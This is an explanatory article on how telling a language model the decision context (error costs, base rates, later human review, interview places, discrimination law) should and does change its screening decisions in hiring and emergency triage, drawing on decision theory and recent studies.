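# Telling a language model how its screening output will be used: what changes in its decisions

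## What a screening model is told and what it has to guess

Screening is a quick first review of a pool of cases to decide which deserve a slower and more expensive look. Recruiters screen job applications, emergency departments screen patients, and scientists writing literature reviews screen thousands of abstracts to find the few dozen studies they need. Large language models, the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this reading. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that roughly 90% of employers rely on AI tools to filter and rank applicants, but qualifies it with "allegedly."

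A *screener* here is a language model that decides which cases in a pool go forward, get a flag or drop out. Its prompt, the written instruction that accompanies the files, states the task but often leaves out the *decision context*, meaning who will review the output, how many places there are, how serious each kind of mistake is and what the law forbids.

### One task, two prompts

An employer has 100 applications for a data analyst post and hands them to a model with this instruction:

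> Here are a job description and 100 résumés. Pick the best candidates.

Now the same task with the context filled in:

> Here are a job description and 100 résumés. Decide which résumés to forward to our two recruiters. They will read every one you forward, interview ten people and make the final choice. Nobody will review the ones you reject. Losing a strong applicant is about five times as bad for us as giving the recruiters a weak one to read. The law forbids us to weigh sex, race, age or pregnancy. If a résumé contains too little to judge, mark it "unsure" and a recruiter will read it.

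The bare prompt sounds like a request for final selection, where the employer wants a few people it could hire immediately, whereas the full prompt asks for screening, where the main concern is to avoid losing a good candidate before a person has seen the file. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a proposal for résumé-screening software, assumes the screening arrangement, in which recruiters use the model's judgement as a reference when they decide whom to advance. The paper also points out that recruiters who are short of time overlook good candidates at this stage even when no model is involved.

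A model given only the bare prompt still has to return a list of some length, based on some idea of merit and some balance between letting weak applicants through and losing strong ones. It fills in whatever the prompt leaves out using habits from training.

A screening model that isn't told how many interview places there are has to guess how selective to be. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave seven models the résumés of information-technology workers one at a time, with a passage warning against bias, and asked whether to interview each person, yes or no. The simplest version didn't give the number of places. The models answered yes for between 68% and 96% of the résumés, depending on the model and the wording of the warning. At those rates, an employer with 200 applicants would interview between 136 and 192 of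 them, which may be right if interviews are free. Another version said that the firm gets more than 200 applications and can interview ten people, but also described the bar as roughly the top 10%. Ten out of 200 is 5%, so an employer can supply the context and still leave the model to choose between two cutoffs.

A model that is given no priority must also guess how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary hospital visits. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of patients to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. In separate queries, they asked how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. Comparing the two answers shows how much risk a model tolerates before it sends a patient to hospital. When the prompt stated no priority, this tolerance varied substantially between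 models and also changed with the reasoning level. A hospital that switches to another supplier's model or changes the reasoning level may therefore change its triage policy unintentionally.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this problem underspecification, meaning that the prompt omits an essential requirement and leaves several valid but incompatible behaviours open. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three everyday tasks (explaining code, advising on trips, writing product descriptions), varied which ones the prompt left out, and checked whether models still met them. In 41.1% of cases, models met the omitted requirement with better than 98% accuracy. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in particular circumstances. When a supplier updated a model, accuracy was almost twice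 as likely to drop by more than 20% on unstated requirements as on stated ones.

None of those tasks is screening, and the models (including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are old by now, so the percentages probably won't carry over. The difference between kinds of requirement probably will. Better models should get better at guessing conventions they can learn from training text, such as putting a summary at the top. But the recruiter has to supply facts that aren't in that text, such as this employer having ten interview slots in March. A reader of the output may not notice that anything was missing, since *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models showed little uncertainty when interpreting underspecified sentences.

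Writing everything down can make the model less accurate, though. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as they added more of them to one prompt. Their longest prompts had 19 requirements. The full prompt above has far fewer, but a company's whole hiring policy might have that many or more.

### Counting the mistakes

A *positive case* is one that the screen exists to catch, such as an emergency, a relevant study, a faulty change to a program or, here, a strong applicant. A *false negative* is a positive case that the screener misses. A *false positive* is a non-positive case that it flags or passes on. *Recall* is the share of positive cases that it catches.

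Suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants are strong. That 20% is the *base rate*, the share of positive cases in the pool before anybody reads a file. Suppose also that the screener gives each applicant an estimated probability of being strong. The *decision threshold* is the probability above which a file goes forward. With invented numbers, one screener at two thresholds might produce this:

| Decision threshold | Strong, passed on | Strong, dropped (false negatives) | Others, passed on (false positives) | Others, dropped | Recall |
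|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 18 | 2 | 24 | 56 | 90% |

The screener read the résumés equally well both times. Only its *operating point*, the pair of error rates produced by its threshold, changed. At a threshold of 0.7, it missed half of the strong applicants and let through 5% of the others, so the recruiters got 14 files. At 0.3, it missed a tenth of the strong applicants and let through 30% of the others, so they got 42.

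Which threshold is better depends on the *cost ratio*, or how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. If the two are equally bad, the strict threshold is better, with 14 mistakes against 26. At the five-to-one ratio in the full prompt, the lenient threshold is better, with a total cost of 34 units against 54 (ten misses at five each, plus four false positives at one each). The two thresholds tie at a ratio of 2.5. Decision theory has a short formula that turns any cost ratio into an exact threshold. The bare prompt contains no ratio, so an employer who gets the strict list back can't tell whether the model read the résumés badly or used a strict threshold.

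Base rates matter because they change the mix of errors even when the test stays the same. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a medical test that catches 90% of the sick and correctly clears 90% of the healthy. If 50 of 100 patients are sick, it produces on average five false negatives and five false positives. If only ten are sick, it produces on average one false negative and nine false positives, so somebody who sees only the mistakes might think the test had changed.

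A screener may also *abstain*, meaning it declines to decide or refers the case to someone else. Castleman and colleagues had nine models compare pairs of résumés constructed so that one applicant was better qualified, and let the models choose neither. For the median model, 93% of the errors were needless abstentions, and only 7% were choices of the weaker applicant. Whether this caution is sensible depends on what happens to the undecided files. If a recruiter reads them, an abstention takes the recruiter a few minutes, but if the software treats anything other than a yes as a no, an abstention on a strong applicant is a false negative. Castleman and colleagues think models in high-stakes decisions should lean towards abstaining, which seems right when a recruiter reads the undecided files. They also note that many real systems force a choice.

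All of these counts depend on somebody knowing which 20 applicants are strong. With the bare prompt, the model has to choose its own meaning of "best", and an easy one is how closely a résumé matches the job description. According to *AutoScreen-FW*, earlier screening methods mostly measured this match. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, calls such a measure a proxy, meaning an observed score from which people draw conclusions about something broader. The *proxy gap* is the difference between what a screener in effect selects for and what the people using its output want.

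*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a widely deployed health care algorithm predicted patients' medical spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its spending predictions appeared equally sound for Black and White patients, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Moving the threshold does not fix such a gap, because the cases are ranked in the wrong order. Good results on the stand-in do not reveal the problem either. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that detecting it requires a separate measure of the real target.

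### What a "no" means in each role

Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 studies of people making decisions with the help of language models and found 17 different roles for the model, from data processor to generator of counterarguments. In most screening, the model either decides alone, filters cases before a person decides, or gives a second opinion on a case that a person also judges. Korevaar and colleagues divide medical tests in a similar way. A replacement test takes over from an existing one, a triage test comes before it and determines who gets it, and an add-on test comes afterwards.

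When the model is the sole decider, a "no" leads to rejection and a "yes" leads to an interview or a treatment, and nobody catches a mistake in either. When it is a first filter, a person will check each "yes", but a "no" is usually final because nobody reopens the file. A filter can therefore be useful with an accuracy that would be unacceptable in a sole decider. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test that catches 99.9% of sick people but clears only 30% of healthy people. As a filter, it spares those 30% further testing and misses one in a thousand sick people, but as the only test it would label 70% of healthy people sick.

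Real clinics accept many false positives at screening in order to miss fewer cases. *Validation of a criterion-based screening and triage pathway for adult ADHD* describes a deliberately inclusive first check on referrals for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The check caught everyone whom the full assessment later diagnosed, but that was only six people, judging by the paper's percentages, and the true recall could be as low as 61%. Only about one in five of the people it sent forward had the condition. That rate would be terrible for a diagnosis, but the check still let the clinic skip the full assessment for 39.6% of referrals.

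High recall isn't always the right goal for a filter, however. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled a quick test used before a scarce laboratory test. In their model, a quick test that rarely raised false alarms led to more cases found overall, because false alarms would have used up laboratory places. Having only ten interview slots creates the same kind of shortage. Limited places can therefore call for a stricter screen even when the harm from a miss calls for a more lenient one, and a prompt that mentions only one of these gives a one-sided picture of the job.

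When a model gives a second opinion, the effect of its verdict depends on how it is combined with the recruiter's. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a paper on how to report studies of diagnostic tests, describes an "OR" rule, under which one positive result is enough, and an "AND" rule, under which every test must be positive. If a recruiter and a model work under the OR rule, the model's "yes" can advance an applicant the recruiter turned down, but its "no" can't eliminate anyone the recruiter approved. Under the AND rule, the model's "no" eliminates the applicant whatever the recruiter decides. The AND rule also applies when the model screens applicants before a recruiter does, since an applicant needs a "yes" from both.

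The role can also affect the verdict. Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 100 radiology reports with seven different role prompts. Fifty of the reports came from patients with a blood clot in the lung, and the model caught 40 to 47 of them, depending on the prompt. Some of the prompts also included a verdict from a doctor or another model, so the role wasn't the only thing that changed.

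### Kinds of evidence

Theory shows how a careful decision-maker should respond to context, but not how models actually respond. A *matched-prompt experiment* keeps the case fixed and changes only the sentences about context, so researchers can attribute a changed verdict to those sentences. The cases are often invented or tidied up, though, which can make models look better than they are. Castleman and colleagues found that the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average when they moved from constructed résumés to real ones from a Reddit forum. Tests on real records show how many positive cases a screener would have missed in practice, but the "right answers" in those records are earlier human decisions, which may be wrong. In an audit of model-written code, researchers ask a model to build a prediction tool and then read the program to see what it predicts. This shows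 directly which target the model chose, although, as Zhang and Coston stress, a correct target doesn't establish that anybody should deploy the tool.

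## What each piece of context should change, in theory

A stated base rate should change the screener's estimate of the probability that a case is positive. Being told how bad each kind of error is should change its decision threshold. Limits on interview places and laws about hiring rates apply to the whole applicant pool, so a model that reads one file at a time can't comply with them on its own.

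### Error costs

Take a patient who needs emergency care with probability p. Let c_FN be the cost of a false negative and c_FP the cost of a false positive, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Dropping the case is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging costs no more than dropping when

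> (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

> Flag the case when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose the probability p that a patient is in danger is 0.2. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 and the screener should drop the case, because the expected loss is 0.2 for dropping it and 0.8 for flagging it. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.091. The expected loss from dropping the case rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2, while the expected loss from flagging it stays at 0.8, so the screener should flag it even though the patient is probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

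The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how bad one error must be relative to the other for a given threshold to be best. The strict threshold of 0.7 in the earlier table of 100 applicants suits an employer who finds a wasted interview 2.3 times as bad as a lost strong applicant. The lenient threshold of 0.3 suits an employer who finds a lost strong applicant 2.3 times as bad as a wasted interview. At the five-to-one ratio in the full prompt, the best threshold is about 0.17, which is more lenient than either. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so they in effect use a threshold of 0.50, which treats both errors as equally bad.

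Only the ratio between the costs of the two errors matters. A prompt that says the errors cost $100 and $1,000 should produce the same decisions as one that says they cost $1 million and $10 million, although the second sounds much more alarming.

A single ratio assumes that every miss is equally bad. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. So the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $20 payment only at about 34%. The same problem arises in emergency departments, where a missed heart attack is far worse than a missed broken finger, but a sentence about "the cost of a miss" lumps them together.

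None of these consequences should affect p. If one in five patients with a certain set of symptoms needs emergency care, that stays true however much the hospital fears a lawsuit. A model that raises p when the prompt makes misses sound worse, and also lowers its threshold, counts the harm of a miss twice. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should not flag a patient with p = 0.06. But if the warning pushes its estimate up to 0.10, it flags the patient, and a doctor who reads "10%" on the screen overestimates the patient's risk.

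Elkan recommends separating the two steps by training a classifier on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its probabilities. A hospital could do the same with a language model by asking only for p and applying the threshold in ordinary software. But the formula needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about one in five patients with an estimate of 0.2 really is an emergency. Elkan describes a common type of simple classifier that usually ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too extreme. The remedy is to find the best threshold by trial on real cases, which should also work for a language model with the same fault.

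### Base rates

A base rate should move p because it is evidence about the case. Suppose a résumé's contents are four times as likely if the applicant is strong as if they aren't. In a pool where 20% of applicants are strong, the odds that an applicant is strong are 1 to 4 before anyone reads the résumé. The résumé multiplies those odds by four, making them even, so p = 0.5. In a pool where 5% are strong, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the same résumé raises them to 4 to 19, so p is about 0.17.

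Elkan proves a general formula for this. If p is correct for a pool with base rate b, the correct probability in a pool with base rate b′ is

> p′ = b′ × (p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so it is the same for both pools. If the two errors are equally bad, the applicant goes forward from the first pool but not from the second. If wrongly rejecting someone is five times as bad as wrongly advancing them, the applicant goes forward from both, though only just from the second.

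According to the formula, when the stated base rate falls from 20% to 5%, the odds for every applicant should shrink to about a fifth of their previous value. An applicant with a probability of 0.5 should drop to 0.17, but one at 0.95 should drop only to 0.80. If a model instead subtracts the same amount from every applicant's probability, it has become stricter without using the base rate properly.

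Elkan's formula assumes that the pools differ only in their share of strong applicants, and that strong and weak applicants each look the same on paper in both pools. If the second pool is full of weak applicants who have polished their résumés with a chatbot, a good résumé is weaker evidence there than in the first pool, and p should fall further than the formula gives.

In a real prompt, a statement about costs can also imply something about the base rate. A hospital that writes "missing an emergency here would be catastrophic" may be hinting that its patients are unusually sick, so a model could reasonably raise p a little after reading it. Experimenters can rule out that explanation by stating the same base rate in both versions of the prompt.

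### Later human review

When a person checks the screener's work, some errors do less harm, and which ones depends on which verdicts the person checks. Suppose an employer loses 50 units from a bad hire, 1 from a wasted interview and 10 from missing a strong applicant. If the model hires people directly, its threshold should be 50 / (50 + 10), or 0.83. If recruiters interview everyone it passes and always spot the weak applicants, a false positive wastes only an interview, and the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 10), or 0.09. If they miss one weak applicant in ten, the average loss from a false positive is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6, and the threshold is 6 / (6 + 10), or 0.375.

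Now suppose that the model's "yes" is final but a recruiter rereads the files it drops. The recruiter can catch good candidates the model wrongly rejected, but nobody checks the ones it accepted, so the threshold for a "yes" should go up. So the sentence "a human will review your output" alone doesn't determine which way the threshold should move. A model that becomes more lenient after reading it is acting as if the human checks the cases that go forward.

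Review also makes uncertain candidates more attractive, an effect that no threshold on p captures. Suppose applicant A is certain to be worth 70 to the employer, and applicant B is equally likely to be worth 95 or 40. B's average is 67.5, so an employer who must hire one of them from the résumés alone should hire A. But if the employer can interview both and then hire the better one, half the time B turns out to be worth 95 and gets the job, and otherwise A does. The hire's expected value is then (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5.

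If B turns out badly, the employer now loses only an interview. If A already has one interview place, B is a better choice for the second than C, an applicant who is certain to be worth 80, even though C's average is 12.5 points higher than B's. Interviewing A and C leads to a hire worth 80, while interviewing A and B leads to a hire worth 82.5 on average.

The advantage depends on how much the interview reveals. If interviewers judge B correctly four times out of five, the expected result falls from 82.5 to 77. If their judgement is no better than a coin toss, they should ignore it and hire A, for an expected result of 70, so interviewing B gains them nothing.

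### A test with a conventional algorithm

The best quantitative evidence on this effect comes from Xu and Zhang's *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*. They studied fairness-aware algorithms, which predict applicants' job performance while keeping the selection rates of minority and majority applicants close together. They write that almost all such algorithms are designed as if their output were the final choice, although human resources managers usually interview the applicants selected.

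Xu and Zhang compared a hiring version and a screening version of the same algorithm. The hiring version ranks applicants by expected performance and selects from the top until the places are filled. The screening version ranks them by the performance expected of them if they pass the interview, because those who fail never join the firm. With a pass mark of 70, A in the example above would count as 70 and B as 95.

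This ranking doesn't account for how often an applicant would fail, and B would fail half the time. Xu and Zhang derive it by assuming that interviews are cheap enough that the only limit that matters is the number of hires. They then use it in tests where interview places are limited.

The fairness condition gives risk a second role. The algorithm is not allowed to see applicants' race, so it adds a bonus for the probability that an applicant belongs to the minority. Xu and Zhang give an example with two invented applicants, in a population where minority members score lower on a test than equally able majority members. Alice has a low score and an expected performance of 3.68, while Bob has a high score and an expected performance of 6.32. The hiring version puts Alice ahead, by 9.11 to 8.89, because her low score makes her more likely to belong to the minority. The screening version puts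 Bob ahead, by 14.70 to 12.00, because the interview will remove most of the outcomes in which he would be a poor choice.

For the test on real data, Xu and Zhang used records of 7,890 people in entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Each record had a supervisor's performance rating from 1 to 5 and 120 measurements from the time of hiring, including personality tests, work history and answers about hypothetical situations at work. They trained on 70% of the records and tested on the rest. The firm had to hire 10% of the pool, with a minority hiring rate at least as high as the majority's. Xu and Zhang then varied how many people each version could send to interview, to find the smallest number that would reach a given quality of hire.

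To get 90% of the best possible quality, the hiring version had to send 27% of the pool to interview and the screening version 24%. With 1,000 applicants, that means 240 interviews instead of 270, or 11% fewer. The reduction ranged from 6% to 14% at other quality targets and reached 18% on simulated data.

A real firm would probably save less than this, because the simulated interviewers always picked the best group of candidates the rules allowed. The records also cover only people the company had already hired.

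The algorithm was a small, conventional neural network, not a language model. In the University of Florida's article about the study, *To hire the right job candidate, humans and machines should clear up*, Xu explains that the people involved know about the later interviews, "but the AI doesn't know that." The researchers changed the quantity that the algorithm predicts rather than adding a sentence to a prompt. Their result estimates how much a screener can gain by treating its task as screening, but it does not show whether a language model would make the adjustment after reading about the interviews.

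### Number of places

An employer with 200 applicants and ten interview places wants the best ten, but no résumé shows on its own whether its owner is among them. Suppose a model gives an applicant p = 0.6. That applicant should get an interview if six others in the pool have higher scores, but not if forty do, even though the file and p are the same in both cases.

The cutoff that a quota implies depends on the whole pool. A model that reads one file at a time, as the models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment did, may correctly infer that ten places for 200 people calls for strictness and still lack the information to set the cutoff.

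The employer can solve this with a ranking. The model scores all 200 files, and ordinary software sorts the scores and takes the top ten. The scores must be fine enough to separate the tenth applicant from the eleventh. If the model's only output for thirty applicants is "strong", the software has no basis for choosing among them.

Knowing the distribution of scores also helps. Suppose scores in past rounds followed a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. About 5% of applicants score above 76, so the employer can put that cutoff in the prompt and the model can apply it to each file separately. With 200 applicants drawn at random, ten will pass on average, but the number will fall between 7 and 13 in about three rounds out of four, so an employer with exactly ten interview places still has to rank the applicants.

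How bad each error is and how many places there are can imply different thresholds, in which case the stricter one applies. If wrongly rejecting someone is ten times as bad as wrongly interviewing someone, everyone with p of at least 0.091 deserves an interview, which might be 60 people. With only ten places, the employer has to stop at the tenth-highest p, which might be 0.7, and small changes in the ratio no longer affect who gets in. In a very weak pool, where only six people reach 0.091, that threshold applies again and four places should stay empty. The model can leave them empty if told to "select up to ten", but not if told to "select ten".

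### Legal limits

An instruction to obey discrimination law covers two kinds of rules, one about the inputs to a decision and the other about its outcomes. Xu and Zhang explain the American versions. The ban on *disparate treatment* forbids an employer to use race, sex or another protected characteristic in the decision. The ban on *disparate impact* applies when a procedure selects one group at a much lower rate than another and the employer can't justify the gap by a business need.

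A model can follow a rule about inputs one file at a time. To check whether it does, a researcher can change only the name on a résumé, from a man's to a woman's. Neither p nor the verdict should change. This test doesn't catch every violation, because other facts can stand in for the forbidden one. Xu and Zhang mention a résumé screener that Amazon built and later scrapped. It had no direct access to anyone's sex, but it had learned from past hiring data to mark down graduates of women's colleges.

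Applying a rule about outcomes requires counts. The best-known American rule of this kind is in guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

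Suppose that 120 men and 80 women apply, and the screener passes 48 of the men and 24 of the women. The pass rates are 40% and 30%, and 30 / 40 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. If the screener passed two more women, their rate would be 32.5% and the ratio would be 0.81, which is above 0.8. Nobody could find the problem by rereading the file of any one of the 56 women who were rejected. Each decision might look reasonable, and a model that saw only one file could not calculate either rate.

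When there are few places, a single selection can change the ratio a lot. If seven men and three women get the ten interviews, the rates are 5.8% and 3.75%, and the ratio is 0.64. If one of those men is replaced by a woman, both rates are 5%. The guidelines allow for this. A larger gap may not count as adverse impact when it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count when it is both statistically and practically significant.

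Even a model that reads the entire pool can't know the result of the whole hiring process, because the interviews haven't happened yet. Under the guidelines, the agencies look first at that result, called the "bottom line". If the employer in the first example passes 48 men and 24 women but hires six men and four women, the hiring rates are equal, and the agencies would not usually examine the screening step separately.

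A model also cannot repair a low ratio by giving the women extra points. Xu and Zhang point out that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who sees a ratio of 0.75 should look for a criterion that shuts women out without predicting good work, and change it for everyone. The employer needs results from many files to find such a criterion.

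The choice between a threshold and a ranking also has legal consequences. Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify using it to rank people. An employer who turns to ranking because interview places are limited may therefore need better evidence that the model's scores predict performance.

The guidelines may not last much longer. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review on October 16, 2026 that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, and its agenda projected that the rule would take effect in January 2027. Liability for disparate impact comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964 itself, so private lawsuits would still be possible, and some states have their own rules. The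 arithmetic would be the same under any rule that compares selection rates.

### Predictions

The predictions in this table assume calibrated probabilities and context sentences that give away nothing else about the pool.

| Context in the prompt | Estimated probability p | Decision | Is one file enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is worse than a false alarm | No change | Threshold falls to 1 / (1 + cost ratio) | Yes |
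| Positive cases are rarer than the model assumed | Falls, with the odds shrinking by the same factor for every file | Threshold stays put and fewer cases reach it | Yes |
| People check the cases that go forward | No change | Threshold falls, and uncertain candidates with a high best case move up | Yes for the threshold; weighing one candidate against another takes both files |
| People check the cases that the model drops | No change | Threshold rises | Yes |
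| There is a fixed number of places | No change | The highest-ranked cases go forward until the places run out | No: it takes a ranking, or a known score distribution to come close |
| The law forbids the use of a fact, such as sex | The same for two files that differ only in that fact | The same for both files | Yes for the fact itself; finding stand-ins for it takes many files |
| The law compares selection rates between groups | No change | No definite change to any single verdict | No: it takes counts for each group, usually from the whole hiring process |

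## Experiments that state the cost of errors and measure the decision

To test whether a stated cost ratio moves a model's decision threshold, researchers have written error costs into prompts and counted how the verdicts change. In emergency triage, many recent models changed their decisions about as much as the stated costs required. But when models could answer a question or decline, raising the penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect on their choices.

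### Emergency triage

Yamin and colleagues took their cases from an earlier test by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in early 2026. In that test, the service missed more than half of the clear emergencies. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within one or two days. The service may have failed to recognize these emergencies, or it may have rated them as likely emergencies but required more certainty before sending anyone to hospital. A sentence stating how harmful each kind of error is might be enough to correct an overly strict threshold, but poor recognition calls for a better model.

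To tell these explanations apart, the researchers used the separate queries described earlier. One was for the probability of an emergency, with no mention of costs, and the other was for a yes-or-no decision on going to hospital immediately. The researchers then looked for the threshold that best explained all of a model's decisions, given its own probabilities.

Suppose a model answers no for patients whose probability of an emergency it estimates at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, and yes for everyone at 0.25 or above. Its threshold is about 0.2, which implies a cost ratio of (1 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 4. The model acts as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Real decisions don't switch so cleanly from no to yes, so the researchers fitted a curve for the chance of a yes at each probability and derived the threshold from that. A single threshold per model and prompt generally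 accounted for 80% to 100% of the decisions.

Doctors wrote the cases, and each appears in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. The main analysis used 576 versions, of which 64 were clear emergencies. It left out 384 in which the doctors agreed that the patient needed prompt attention but weren't sure whether that meant the emergency department. A wider analysis of 1,248 versions included those 384, added 288 versions of textbook cases and counted 640 versions as emergencies. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis come from only four cases. A model that misjudges every version of one case loses 25 percentage points of recall, so the recall figures are less precise than they would be with 64 separate cases.

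ChatGPT Health missed 33 of the 64 emergencies and sent 51 of the other patients (about 10%) to hospital unnecessarily. With no priority in the prompt, the other models in the comparison each missed at most four emergencies and made between 61 and 143 unnecessary referrals (12% to 28% of the other patients). If a miss is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, ChatGPT Health's errors are equivalent to 216 unnecessary referrals, while even four misses combined with 143 unnecessary referrals would be equivalent to only 163. If the two errors are equally bad, though, ChatGPT Health's 84 errors could be the better result.

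Given one emergency and one other case, the models in this comparison gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore suspect that most of the difference in performance came from the thresholds.

To test whether a prompt could move those thresholds, they stated seven cost ratios, from 1:100 (an unnecessary visit is a hundred times as bad as a miss) to 100:1. They describe these statements as ordinary language that a clinic might use. But in their sample prompt for 10:1, they list a cost of 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, tell the model that it has training in decision analysis, and ask it to minimize the expected cost. This gives the model much more help than a hospital would by writing "missing an emergency is ten times as bad."

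With a stated ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. (The researchers don't specify whether this is a relative increase or 50 percentage points.) In the wider set, the increase was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. Catching more emergencies without more unnecessary referrals is surprising, because a lower threshold usually brings more false positives. Possibly none of the other patients in the first set, which was small, had probabilities between the old and new thresholds, or the stated ratio may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

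How closely a model followed the stated ratio depended on the model and on whether it could reason, meaning that it generates intermediate text before its answer:

- GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning followed the ratio closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning level, but not far enough. The shortfall was largest at extreme ratios such as 1:10 and 100:1.
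- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved when reasoning was off. Their thresholds stayed low whatever the prompt stated, so they went on referring patients readily even when told that unnecessary visits were much worse than misses.

A hospital that states 10:1 to a Claude model will therefore get decisions that reflect a milder ratio. The researchers propose using a modest number of local cases that doctors have already reviewed to find the instruction that produces the desired balance for that model. The hospital could also apply the threshold in its own software. In another version of the experiment, the prompt gave the threshold itself ("at least 0.09") instead of the costs. The results were similar, so working out the threshold from the ratio was evidently not the main obstacle for the models that failed.

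This explains only part of ChatGPT Health's performance. The version that Ramaswamy's team tested is no longer available, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions, safeguards or configuration, so Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce it and compared its published decisions with the bare GPT-5-mini model. The service also caught fewer emergencies than was possible using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, and changing the threshold can't close that part of the gap.

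Their description of ChatGPT Health as strongly favouring fewer referrals is also hard to reconcile with the default ratios they recovered for the bare models, including GPT-5-mini, which all put more weight on avoiding misses. The service's hidden instructions could explain the difference, as could poor calibration, which they found in most of the models. A model that refers patients when it puts the probability of an emergency at 0.2 or higher treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, but it still sends real emergencies home if it gives them a probability of 0.15.

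The design also can't show whether the stated ratio led a model to lower its threshold or to raise its estimate of the danger, because the researchers asked for the probability only in a query that didn't state the costs.

### Diabetes risk

The models that failed in the triage experiment were small or had reasoning switched off. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four models without letting them reason. Two were smaller (Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two were larger (Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B), and all are now old. Each model read measurements such as age, blood glucose and body mass index for 768 women from a public dataset, and classified each woman's risk of developing diabetes with one word, HIGH or LOW.

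With no statement about costs, all four models leaned towards HIGH, flagging 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes but also 51% to 72% of those who didn't. The researchers then added a sentence giving one of 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in one of three wordings. The original wording used the terms "cost of a false negative" and "cost of a false positive" and explained what false negatives and false positives are. Another replaced the terms with plain descriptions, and the third read "A missed diagnosis is 20-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert," with the number varying.

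Even telling the models that both errors were equally bad shifted every model towards LOW. For the median patient, the odds of HIGH fell by between 22% and 68%, depending on the model. This shift makes sense if the models had been treating misses as worse than false alarms by default.

The main test checked whether the models used the size of the ratio correctly. When a miss goes from twice as bad as a false alarm to 20 times as bad, HIGH should become more likely. When a false alarm goes from twice as bad as a miss to 20 times as bad, HIGH should become less likely. A model that merely reacts to a bigger number moves the same way both times. Liu and colleagues report average changes on a logarithmic scale, which this table converts into multipliers for the odds of HIGH:

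| Model and wording | Miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad (odds should rise) | False alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad (odds should fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | × 2.0 | × 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, original | × 1.6 | × 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, "missed diagnosis" | × 0.23 | × 1.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |

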